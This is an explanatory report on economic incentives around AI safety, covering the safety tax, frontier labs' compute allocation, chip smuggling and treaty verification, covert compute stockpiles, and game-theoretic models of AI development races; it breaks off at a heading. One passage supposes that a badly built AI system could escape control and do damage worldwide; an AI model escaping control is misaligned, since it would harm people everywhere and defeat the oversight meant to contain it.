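# Incentives for AI alignment investment and against covert compute stockpiles

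## Alignment spending, hidden compute and the payoffs behind them

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and checking that it does. It takes money, staff, time and compute (the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems). A company that puts more of these resources into alignment has less left for making its products stronger or releasing them earlier. Economists of AI safety call this loss of speed, performance or profit the safety tax.

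Governments face a related decision about their AI chips. Several proposed agreements would have states declare how many chips they hold and let inspectors check their use. A state that distrusts its rivals may prefer to leave some chips undeclared, or to put them where nobody can bomb or seize them. Both decisions depend on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose from each option, which laws, markets, treaties and threats can change.

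### A company dividing its chips

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published more than most labs about how it uses its compute. Its S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, reported $8.95 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be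 able to see how labs allocate compute.

The 6% figure covers one week, by the company's own count, and includes all "safety work", which is a wider category than alignment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts three things as safety research: alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation. The share for alignment alone is presumably lower.

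In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan explains that extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research, the work that makes models stronger, because a chip running safety experiments can't do either at the same time. If it comes from serving customers, the company loses sales now, and Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand already exceeds the compute it has. If it comes from capability research, the next model arrives later. Gan notes that larger shares have been pledged or proposed: OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages have different denominators, so they are only loosely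 comparable.

An AI company pays the whole safety tax, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the share of the catastrophe risk from a developer's speed that falls on others. Researchers use models of AI races to estimate how much underinvestment follows. One remedy is a common rule that limits every competitor at once, and this seems to be the only kind of slowdown Anthropic will accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the company will not slow the frontier on its own.

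### A state declaring its chips

No treaty yet obliges a state to declare its AI chips, so the closest real case to hiding them from a treaty is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's compute. This unit counts different AI chips by their performance relative to one Nvidia H100. Most of the chips left the legal supply chain through diversion, which means moving them from their declared buyer, place or use to an undeclared one. The sellers broke US rules, but China had not promised to declare the chips, and reselling them inside China is legal.

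If Washington and Beijing agreed to count every advanced chip, China would have to decide whether to declare its large stock of chips that manufacturers' records list as belonging to buyers in other countries. Declaring them would confirm the smuggling and subject the chips to inspection and any limits the agreement set. Hiding them would keep them available for a covert project, which is AI development hidden from the governments or inspectors entitled to know of it. But hiding them would also be risky, because diversion leaves traces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites customs data in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

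Such an agreement would need verification, meaning checks by which one party confirms that another is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared compute does what its owner reports from checking that no undeclared compute exists, whether in a secret data centre or in a large scattered collection of chips. Inspectors could succeed completely at the first task and still miss smuggled chips.

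### Secrecy, protection and storage

The phrase "secret AI bunker" combines three properties that a site can have separately: secrecy, physical protection, and storage of chips for later use. If a government builds a data centre inside a mountain, reports it, and opens it to inspectors every month, the site is protected but not secret. Another government might hide its chips by putting a few racks in each of fifty rented warehouses, but they would have almost no protection, since a single lorry could empty any one building. A third might keep chips in crates for a later crisis, with or without telling anyone. A hardened stockpile is any store of AI chips protected against attack or seizure, whether declared or hidden.

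Secrecy makes a breach of an agreement harder to find. Protection makes it harder to stop once found, because other states can no longer rely on cutting the power or destroying the building. A store of idle chips shortens breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the prohibited capability. Idle chips may also be harder to detect than working ones because they need no cooling. Analysts can spot large data centres in satellite images by their chillers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. For chips in storage, sales records are therefore a more promising source of evidence than satellite images.

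The motives also differ. A state may fortify a site because it fears terrorists, or because a rival has threatened sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a doctrine that uses such threats to deter any bid for AI dominance. It may store chips as spares or in case of a future export ban. A rule that treated all fortification as evidence of cheating would penalise some states for defending themselves and give them a reason to stop declaring their sites.

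### When cheating pays

Governance can change five quantities that affect whether a party complies or cheats. The gain from cheating is what a party gets if nobody finds out, such as a lead in AI over rivals who kept within the limits. The chance of detection depends on inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers. The loss from being caught may be fines, sanctions or an attack on the site. The value of complying includes ordinary trade and security, and an agreement can raise it through benefit sharing, which gives the parties access to AI services, compute or income in return for compliance. The fifth is the fear that others are cheating, which makes compliance look like a bad deal whatever the treaty offers.

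A worked example shows how they combine. The numbers are illustrative and have no source in data. Let complying be worth 40 to a state, undetected cheating 100, and detected cheating a loss of 60. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating brings on average

100(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 100 − 160*p*.

Cheating has a higher expected payoff than complying when this exceeds 40, which happens when *p* is below 37.5%. In general, the threshold is (*G* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from cheating, *L* is the loss if caught and *C* is the value of complying. A lower threshold means inspectors can deter cheating by catching a smaller share of cheats.

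| Change to the example | Cheating pays while the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Loss on detection doubles, from 60 to 120 | about 27% |
| Value of complying rises from 40 to 70 | about 19% |
| Gain from undetected cheating falls from 100 to 70 | about 23% |
| One chance in four that the rival is cheating, in which case complying is worth nothing | about 44% |

Adding 30 to the value of complying moves the threshold further than adding 60 to the penalty. A state that complies is certain to receive the reward, but a state that cheats is penalized only with probability *p*. At the starting point, one extra unit of reward therefore moves the threshold about 2.7 times as far as one extra unit of penalty. The formula leaves out the expense of rewards, which someone has to pay to every complying party every year, while a penalty that works costs little.

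One possible value for *p* comes from Epoch AI's estimate of compute smuggling, which required a guess about what share of diverted compute had been discovered. Epoch used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If *p* is 25%, cheating in the example is worth 60, compared with the original 40 for complying. Cheating is still slightly better if the penalty doubles, but complying is better if its value rises to 70. However, a state's chance of getting caught can be higher than the share of chips discovered. If a state smuggles four separate batches, each with an independent 25% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 68%, and one discovery often exposes earlier shipments.

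The same calculation applies to a company once there is a rule it could break. A lab required to spend a fixed share of compute on safety could label capability research as safety research, and outsiders would struggle to tell because safety work sometimes makes models more capable too. So far, there are few rules on development speed that a lab could be caught breaking. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop.

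The calculation overstates deterrence in at least three ways. First, it assumes that all detection is timely. If half of all discoveries come after the cheat has reached the prohibited capability and can keep the gain, inspectors must find 75% of cheats to have the same effect as timely detection of 37.5%. Second, it assumes that the cheat expects detection to bring the full penalty. Suppose that detection always ends the project, but the cheat thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other parties will impose the penalty. The expected loss falls from 60 to 20, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises to 50%. Third, it assumes that leaders know the odds of detection. A leader who believes they are 30% when they are really 50% expects 52 from cheating and goes ahead, although the true average is 20 and complying would have brought 40. Changing the real payoffs will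 deter that leader only if the change is large or visible enough to alter the belief.

### How the two choices affect each other

Alignment work needs time as well as chips, and how much a developer gives up by taking that time depends on what its rivals may be doing. In the scenario that Gan calibrates, a year of safety research at 5% of a lab's compute cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure comes from a model fitted to other people's judgments of risk, not from measurement, but it gives an idea of how much a year might help. A developer that takes the year loses some income and releases its product later, even if every large cluster of chips in the world is accounted for. If a rival may be running a covert project, the developer may also lose its lead. Gan represents this pressure as a deadline under which no capability may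 arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake. Suspicion of hidden compute would presumably shorten such a deadline, leaving less time for alignment.

Governments reason similarly. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They add that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from more ambitious safety proposals for fear of falling behind. The last row of the table shows this effect, with a one-in-four suspicion of cheating raising the threshold from 37.5% to about 44% even when nobody has cheated.

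Hidden compute also affects investment in alignment. Safety tests, outside evaluators and duties to report incidents reach only the projects that regulators know about. Managers of a covert project also have reasons to cut corners, because they probably have fewer chips than their declared competitors, they cannot ask outsiders to review their work, and every extra month adds to the risk of exposure. For some dangers, this undoes much of the good that others' restraint achieves. Baker and colleagues point out that if one badly built system could escape control and do damage worldwide, a party that complies alone takes on the disadvantage and removes little of the risk.

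Covert compute may be less dangerous than governments fear. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed US–Chinese agreement, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A rival with only part of the remaining 1.5% would normally develop AI slowly. But a government that cannot see a rival's covert project has to plan for one that is larger or more capable than the estimate implies. Verification is valuable partly because it lets both sides stop planning for that possibility.

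Threats of sabotage could slow AI development and leave more time for alignment, but Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect such a standoff to hold only while each side can see the other's projects clearly and disrupt them. They add that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see in. The threats also give a state a strong reason to hide or bury its chips, which would reduce the visibility that the standoff depends on.

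### The kinds of evidence

No state has yet been subject to an AI agreement with inspections, so the evidence for the five quantities is indirect. Formal models show which way incentives push and how strongly, given their assumptions. Draft treaties specify inspections, penalties and rewards in enough detail for critics to look for loopholes, but they don't show that any government would sign. Engineering estimates of how many chips a state could hide, and for how long, bear most directly on the chance of detection, though many of their inputs are guesses. Experiments, war games and surveys record how people choose under threat and uncertainty, at stakes far below those of a real crisis. The secret and fortified weapons programmes of the last century show how governments acted when the risks were real, but uranium and missiles leave different traces from chips. The recent conduct of AI companies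 and governments is the closest evidence, but it reflects today's payoffs, and most of the penalties and rewards under discussion do not yet exist.

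## Models of why competing developers underinvest in safety

Economists who study the safety tax usually model AI development as a game. They specify what each developer gains from speed and loses in a disaster, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Developers underinvest if they spend less on safety in equilibrium than they would all prefer to spend if they acted together.

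### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later authors still use as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

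A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity as how a firm compares a disaster with another firm winning. When *e* is 1, a firm is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe victory.

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capabilities. A leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If A chose full safety, B could win with any safety level below 0.7. Winning would then be worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A win safely would be worth 0.5, so B would cut its safety and win. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level, *s*, until B no longer prefers winning. Winning gives B at most *s* − 0.3 and losing gives it 0.5*s*, which are equal when *s* is 0.6. A therefore wins with a 40% chance of disaster, although it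 would have preferred to be safer.

In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity rises to 1, the chance is 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose neither team knows any capability, including its own. If both have chosen safety level *s*, each wins half the time. A team that raises its safety by a small amount δ gains δ/2, because its victory is safer in the half of cases where it wins. But its chance of winning falls by δ/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing, so it also loses *es*δ/μ. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is μ/(2*e*).

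When the teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the actual lead. With two teams the lead averages μ/3, so safety averages μ/(3*e*), provided μ is no larger than the enmity *e*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% without information and 67% with it. If μ is 2 and *e* is still 1, uninformed teams choose full safety and there is no risk, but informed teams face a 42% chance of disaster on average, because some draws still put the two teams close together and teams that know they are close cut their safety.

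Both teams lose from this. When μ and *e* are both 1, each team's expected payoff from an informed race, before it learns its capability, is 1/6. It would be 1/2 if both teams had to be fully safe.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that information about rivals' progress can intensify a race or calm it. Rivals who learn that they are close may cut corners on safety, while those who learn that they are far apart may decide that competing hard isn't worthwhile. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely a close race was to begin with.

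### Choosing how fast to go

The teams in that model choose only how careful to be, whereas the labs in Gan's paper on prizes and shared hazard choose how fast to go, with their spending on safety fixed. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months.

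Using less compute for research delays a lab less than one might expect. Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Under these assumptions, a lab that halves the share of its compute used for research, from 50% to 25%, finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

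λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and *v* is the pace of those steps. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At full speed, *H* is about 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three-quarters of this hazard falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which a full-speed lab completes in the last three months.

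Another month of delay gives labs more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, which lowers the hazard, but it also exposes them to dangerous models for longer, which raises it. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the "value of a month". When labs race at 50% research, the extra knowledge cuts the hazard by 10.8% a month and the extra exposure adds 2.6%, for a net reduction of about 8.3% after rounding. A month of delay would then lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points.

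If safety knowledge did not grow over time, delay would only add exposure to risk, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. The case for slowing in this model therefore depends on the assumption that alignment research progresses steadily while labs wait.

### Why the labs go faster than they would together

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month exceeds what the delay costs it. Gan divides this hurdle into three parts:

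- **Discounting.** Money later is worth less than money now. At 3% a year this comes to 0.25% a month, and it is the only part that would matter to labs acting together.
- **The hazard externality.** With three labs, each bears only a third of the hazard its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. It therefore needs a reduction in hazard three times as large, which adds 0.50%.
- **The contest for the prize.** Arriving early improves a lab's chance of becoming the commercial leader. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with a probability of 55%, compared with one-third if all three are level. This adds 7.5%.

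The total is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the hurdle for labs acting together. Such labs ignore the contest because one of them will win the prize whatever pace they all adopt.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab bears all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
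| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

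Devoting more compute to safety reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than slowing down does. If every lab has to devote 25% of its compute to safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also limits their speed, the probability falls to 4.1%. The racing labs serve no customers, which they can do only because the model leaves service revenue out of their payoffs. A real lab would keep some compute for customers, so it would probably speed up less.

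Making safety research more productive has a similar drawback. Labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain in most of the cases Gan tests.

### One cautious lab, open publication and the Accord

Gan finds that if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. If one lab slows slightly from the starting point, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and they speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged.

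Immediate open publication would work much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all build on the same frontier and none could get ahead. Extra research by one lab would raise the danger and bring forward the benefits in the same proportion for everyone, so each lab would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole. Labs would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, even without a rule limiting their speed.

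Real publication falls short of this because even a short lag gives the publishing lab a head start, private research brings back part of the contest, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan's model omits foreign rivals, yet they are probably the main reason a government would oppose such a policy.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Because the Accord doesn't limit speed, the hurdle stays at 8.3% a month and the race continues. The Accord's audits could lower the danger by making labs spend more on safety, but judging by the 53.6% figure, that might achieve little while they race. Making the audits compulsory would not change the result, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

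### What Gan assumes, and where the fit fails

Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the target used to set how quickly safety research reduces danger are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the returns to research compute.

Gan also assumes that labs race at 50% research and sets the strength of the contest to make this an equilibrium. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. If labs also hurry because their managers are overconfident or their investors are impatient, the 7.5% would include those effects too.

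The assumed research share has little effect on the risk. Anthropic's filing suggests that a real lab may spend a larger share on research than the labs in Gan's model, but refitting the model to a 75% research share raises the probability of catastrophe under racing only to 79%.

The assumed danger matters much more. Lowering the probability of catastrophe at full speed from the baseline 75% to 25% reduces the risk that racing adds over a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

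The model cannot be fitted if the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%. A month of delay then removes so little hazard that discounting and the externality alone push labs past 50% research, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. Those estimates cover the future in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than average. But someone who thinks they are about right for a full-speed takeoff too could not use the model to estimate how much of the race comes from the prize.

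The fit also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no contest strength then makes 50% research an equilibrium. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month of exposure is worse and delay gains less. When Gan instead keeps the contest at its baseline strength, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race as fast as they can, at 95% research.

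### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a constant pace and cannot react if a rival changes speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

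The two firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. The result depends on how large the risk is compared with the growth in profits:

- If the risk is low, racing is better for both firms even when they consider their profits together. Permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and prefers racing if it expects a race.
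- If the risk is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

If the risk above the threshold is constant, each cutoff equals the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone.

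In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the risk at 0.9, near the top of the intermediate range. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it paces itself until the rival catches up. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would be better off if they paced themselves.

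Low risk creates a different problem in this model because the firms count only their own lost profits. They can accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. Coordination would not help in that case, because neither firm wants to slow down. The firms would have to bear more of the harm themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

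Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive in this model, whereas in Gan's model it leads labs to speed up. The difference comes from the threshold. When safety improves faster, a firm can grow faster while staying within the threshold, so it gives up less by doing so. Both models may be partly right, since better alignment techniques could make an agreement easier to keep and also tempt labs to go faster without one.

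Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks away can race unseen during the lag and build a lead before its rival responds. In the intermediate range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

Pacing can survive a much longer lag when the risk is higher. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, Fudenberg and Koh's condition gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the risk is 0.6. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the comparison suggests that firms which see less danger need much faster information about each other to trust an agreement. The same would apply to states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper to Gan's, argues that restraint between countries holds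 only if each can act in time when the other secretly advances.

### Racing when the prize isn't worth the risk

Some developers might race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe would harm both players equally, whoever caused it.

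Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the first player to deploy gains 100 on average, and that deployment carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. A player that deploys first expects 100 − 200 = −100. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −200. Deploying is better by 100, even though both players would prefer that nobody deployed. If each player would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe, the expected values become −1,900 and −2,000, and the difference is still 100.

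In Tan's model, the loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever option a player chooses, so it doesn't affect the decision. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The range of cases in which players deploy despite an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters along the way won't slow the race, because they don't reduce the winner's prize.

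This conclusion depends on a developer believing that its rival will deploy anyway and that the rival's deployment would be just as dangerous. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the risk no longer cancels out, because waiting avoids it. That is why greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. Tan acknowledges that timing matters and contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The cancellation effect is therefore a reason to seek an agreement early, while developers still doubt that their rivals are committed to racing.

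Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result by varying the number of firms. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

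Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the same critical value, they spend some of the extra money on safety, which can make AGI less dangerous, but above that value the extra money makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting compute could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms, although it would still delay AGI's arrival.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more optimistic than Gan about what one company's restraint can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, they find that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace. In Gan's model, competitors follow only partially at best and can even do the opposite. The models differ in what firms compete over and what they can divert to safety, and no data yet show which is closer to how real labs behave.

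### Why transparency helps in some models and harms in others

The models reach different conclusions about transparency largely because they define information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. No team can reward a rival's caution or respond to a breach, so a team can use the information only to judge how much safety it can choose and still compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A firm has less reason to race ahead if it knows its rival would soon notice and start racing too.

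Faster information about whether a rival has stopped can sometimes do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing but cannot start again, and that learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping is possible, but slightly faster information can rule it out, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Much faster information solves this problem because a firm that stops can count on its rival to respond promptly.

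| Model | What developers know or believe about their rivals | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Either nothing or their capabilities, before a single choice of safety | Can raise the danger by revealing a close race |
| Gan | Labs take rivals' constant pace as given | Immediate publication of all findings removes the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Their capabilities, after a lag | A shorter lag makes restraint easier to sustain |
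| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Whether they have stopped, after a delay | Helps if news is fast enough, but can harm at intermediate trust |
| Tan | They will deploy if they can | Verification slows development but makes the final stage unstable |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Whether they have credibly committed to caution | A credible commitment slows rivals |

Labs would learn from a public ranking of their unreleased models that they were close to each other. Without an agreed limit on development speed, this would resemble the situation that Armstrong and colleagues warn about. Under an agreement, the same information might be useful because it would show whether any lab had broken the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could provide this information by tracking models before release.

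Gan's proposal goes further than either because publishing a finding lets rivals use it, which removes the lead, whereas monitoring only reveals it. An evaluator who reported a lab's progress without publishing its methods would therefore shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model but leave Gan's contest for the prize in place.

### What can be learned about direction and size

Models are most informative about the direction of an incentive when they reach the same result from different assumptions. Adding competitors increases the danger in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and in Gan's calibrated cases. In Gan's baseline, going from two labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. Developers also behave more recklessly when the prize depends more on small leads. When Gan halves the contest's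 sensitivity to arrival dates, the risk under racing falls to 49%, and *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise finds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous for most parameter values.

The direction of the effect is less certain where it depends on what developers believe. Greater danger restrains firms that expect their rivals to respond, but not firms that expect a race regardless. More formal modeling could not show which belief is more common, but interviews with lab leaders or evidence of how labs react to each other's delays could help.

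None of these models can establish how large the effects are. Gan's figures of 75%, 53.6% and 4.1% follow from assumed dangers and assumed returns to safety research, which nobody has measured for the systems in question. A better estimate of the contest's strength would require data on how much labs change their research spending when a rival pulls ahead. Until such data exist, a regulator can use the models to decide which payoffs to change, but not to calculate how large a fine or subsidy needs to be.

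## Models of penalties, subsidies, liability and profit sharing

A government or an industry body could change developers' payoffs by penalising unsafe work, rewarding safe work, sharing out the winner's profits, making compute or safety research cheaper, or charging developers for the harm they cause. Economists and legal scholars have mostly modelled these instruments one at a time, and several of them make development more dangerous under some conditions. The instruments also require different information, since a penalty depends on a way to recognise unsafe work and profit sharing needs only accounts.

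### Penalties and rewards between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a population of firms that race against each other in pairs. In each round, a firm plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE has a cost and moves the firm forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE is free and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a firm that has always played UNSAFE loses everything with probability *r*. Firms tend to copy strategies that earn more.

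Suppose unsafe work is *s* = 1.5 times as fast as safe work, but a firm that wins the prize through unsafe work loses it with probability *r*. An industry of unsafe firms then earns more than an industry of safe firms if *r* is below 33%. But an unsafe firm competing with a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work tends to spread unless *r* is above 78%. Between 33% and 78% (in general, between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*)), firms tend to adopt unsafe work although they would all earn more if they were all safe.

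Copying a rival's last move doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that starts safe and turns unsafe only after its rival does is one step behind and never catches up.

Han and colleagues therefore add firms that play SAFE and punish. After a rival plays UNSAFE, a punishing firm slows it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and loses some speed itself. If both lose the same amount, mild punishment makes safety spread in only part of the range between 33% and 78%. Punishment that stops the rival completely works in the whole range, even though the punisher stops too. Punishing firms can bear this loss because they still win prizes in their races against other safe firms.

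Punishment slows useful work when the risk is low. If the risk is below 33%, the firms as a group do better by taking it, but effective punishment that takes little to impose still lets safe firms drive out faster ones. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoid that problem. A rewarding firm slows itself down to help safe rivals go faster. If helping slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the receiver by 3, rewarding firms have an advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44%, compared with 78% for safe firms that give no help. Rewarding firms stay rare, because a safe firm that accepts help and gives none does better, but they can shift the population away from unsafe work. Punishment is at least as effective in most of the cases Han and colleagues test. They recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and strong penalties once there is good evidence that it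 is high.

This advice probably gives too much weight to the danger of over-regulation when risks are catastrophic, because a disaster in the model harms only the firm that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, safety would be worthwhile at risks well below 33%, and penalties would be beneficial over a wider range of risks.

The model also assumes that firms can see whether a rival played SAFE, and it describes about 100 firms, whereas only a handful of firms develop frontier AI. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that unsafe work is much rarer when a few firms have far more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of its members, though frontier AI has so few firms that the well-connected ones might make up most of the industry.

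### Sharing the winner's profits

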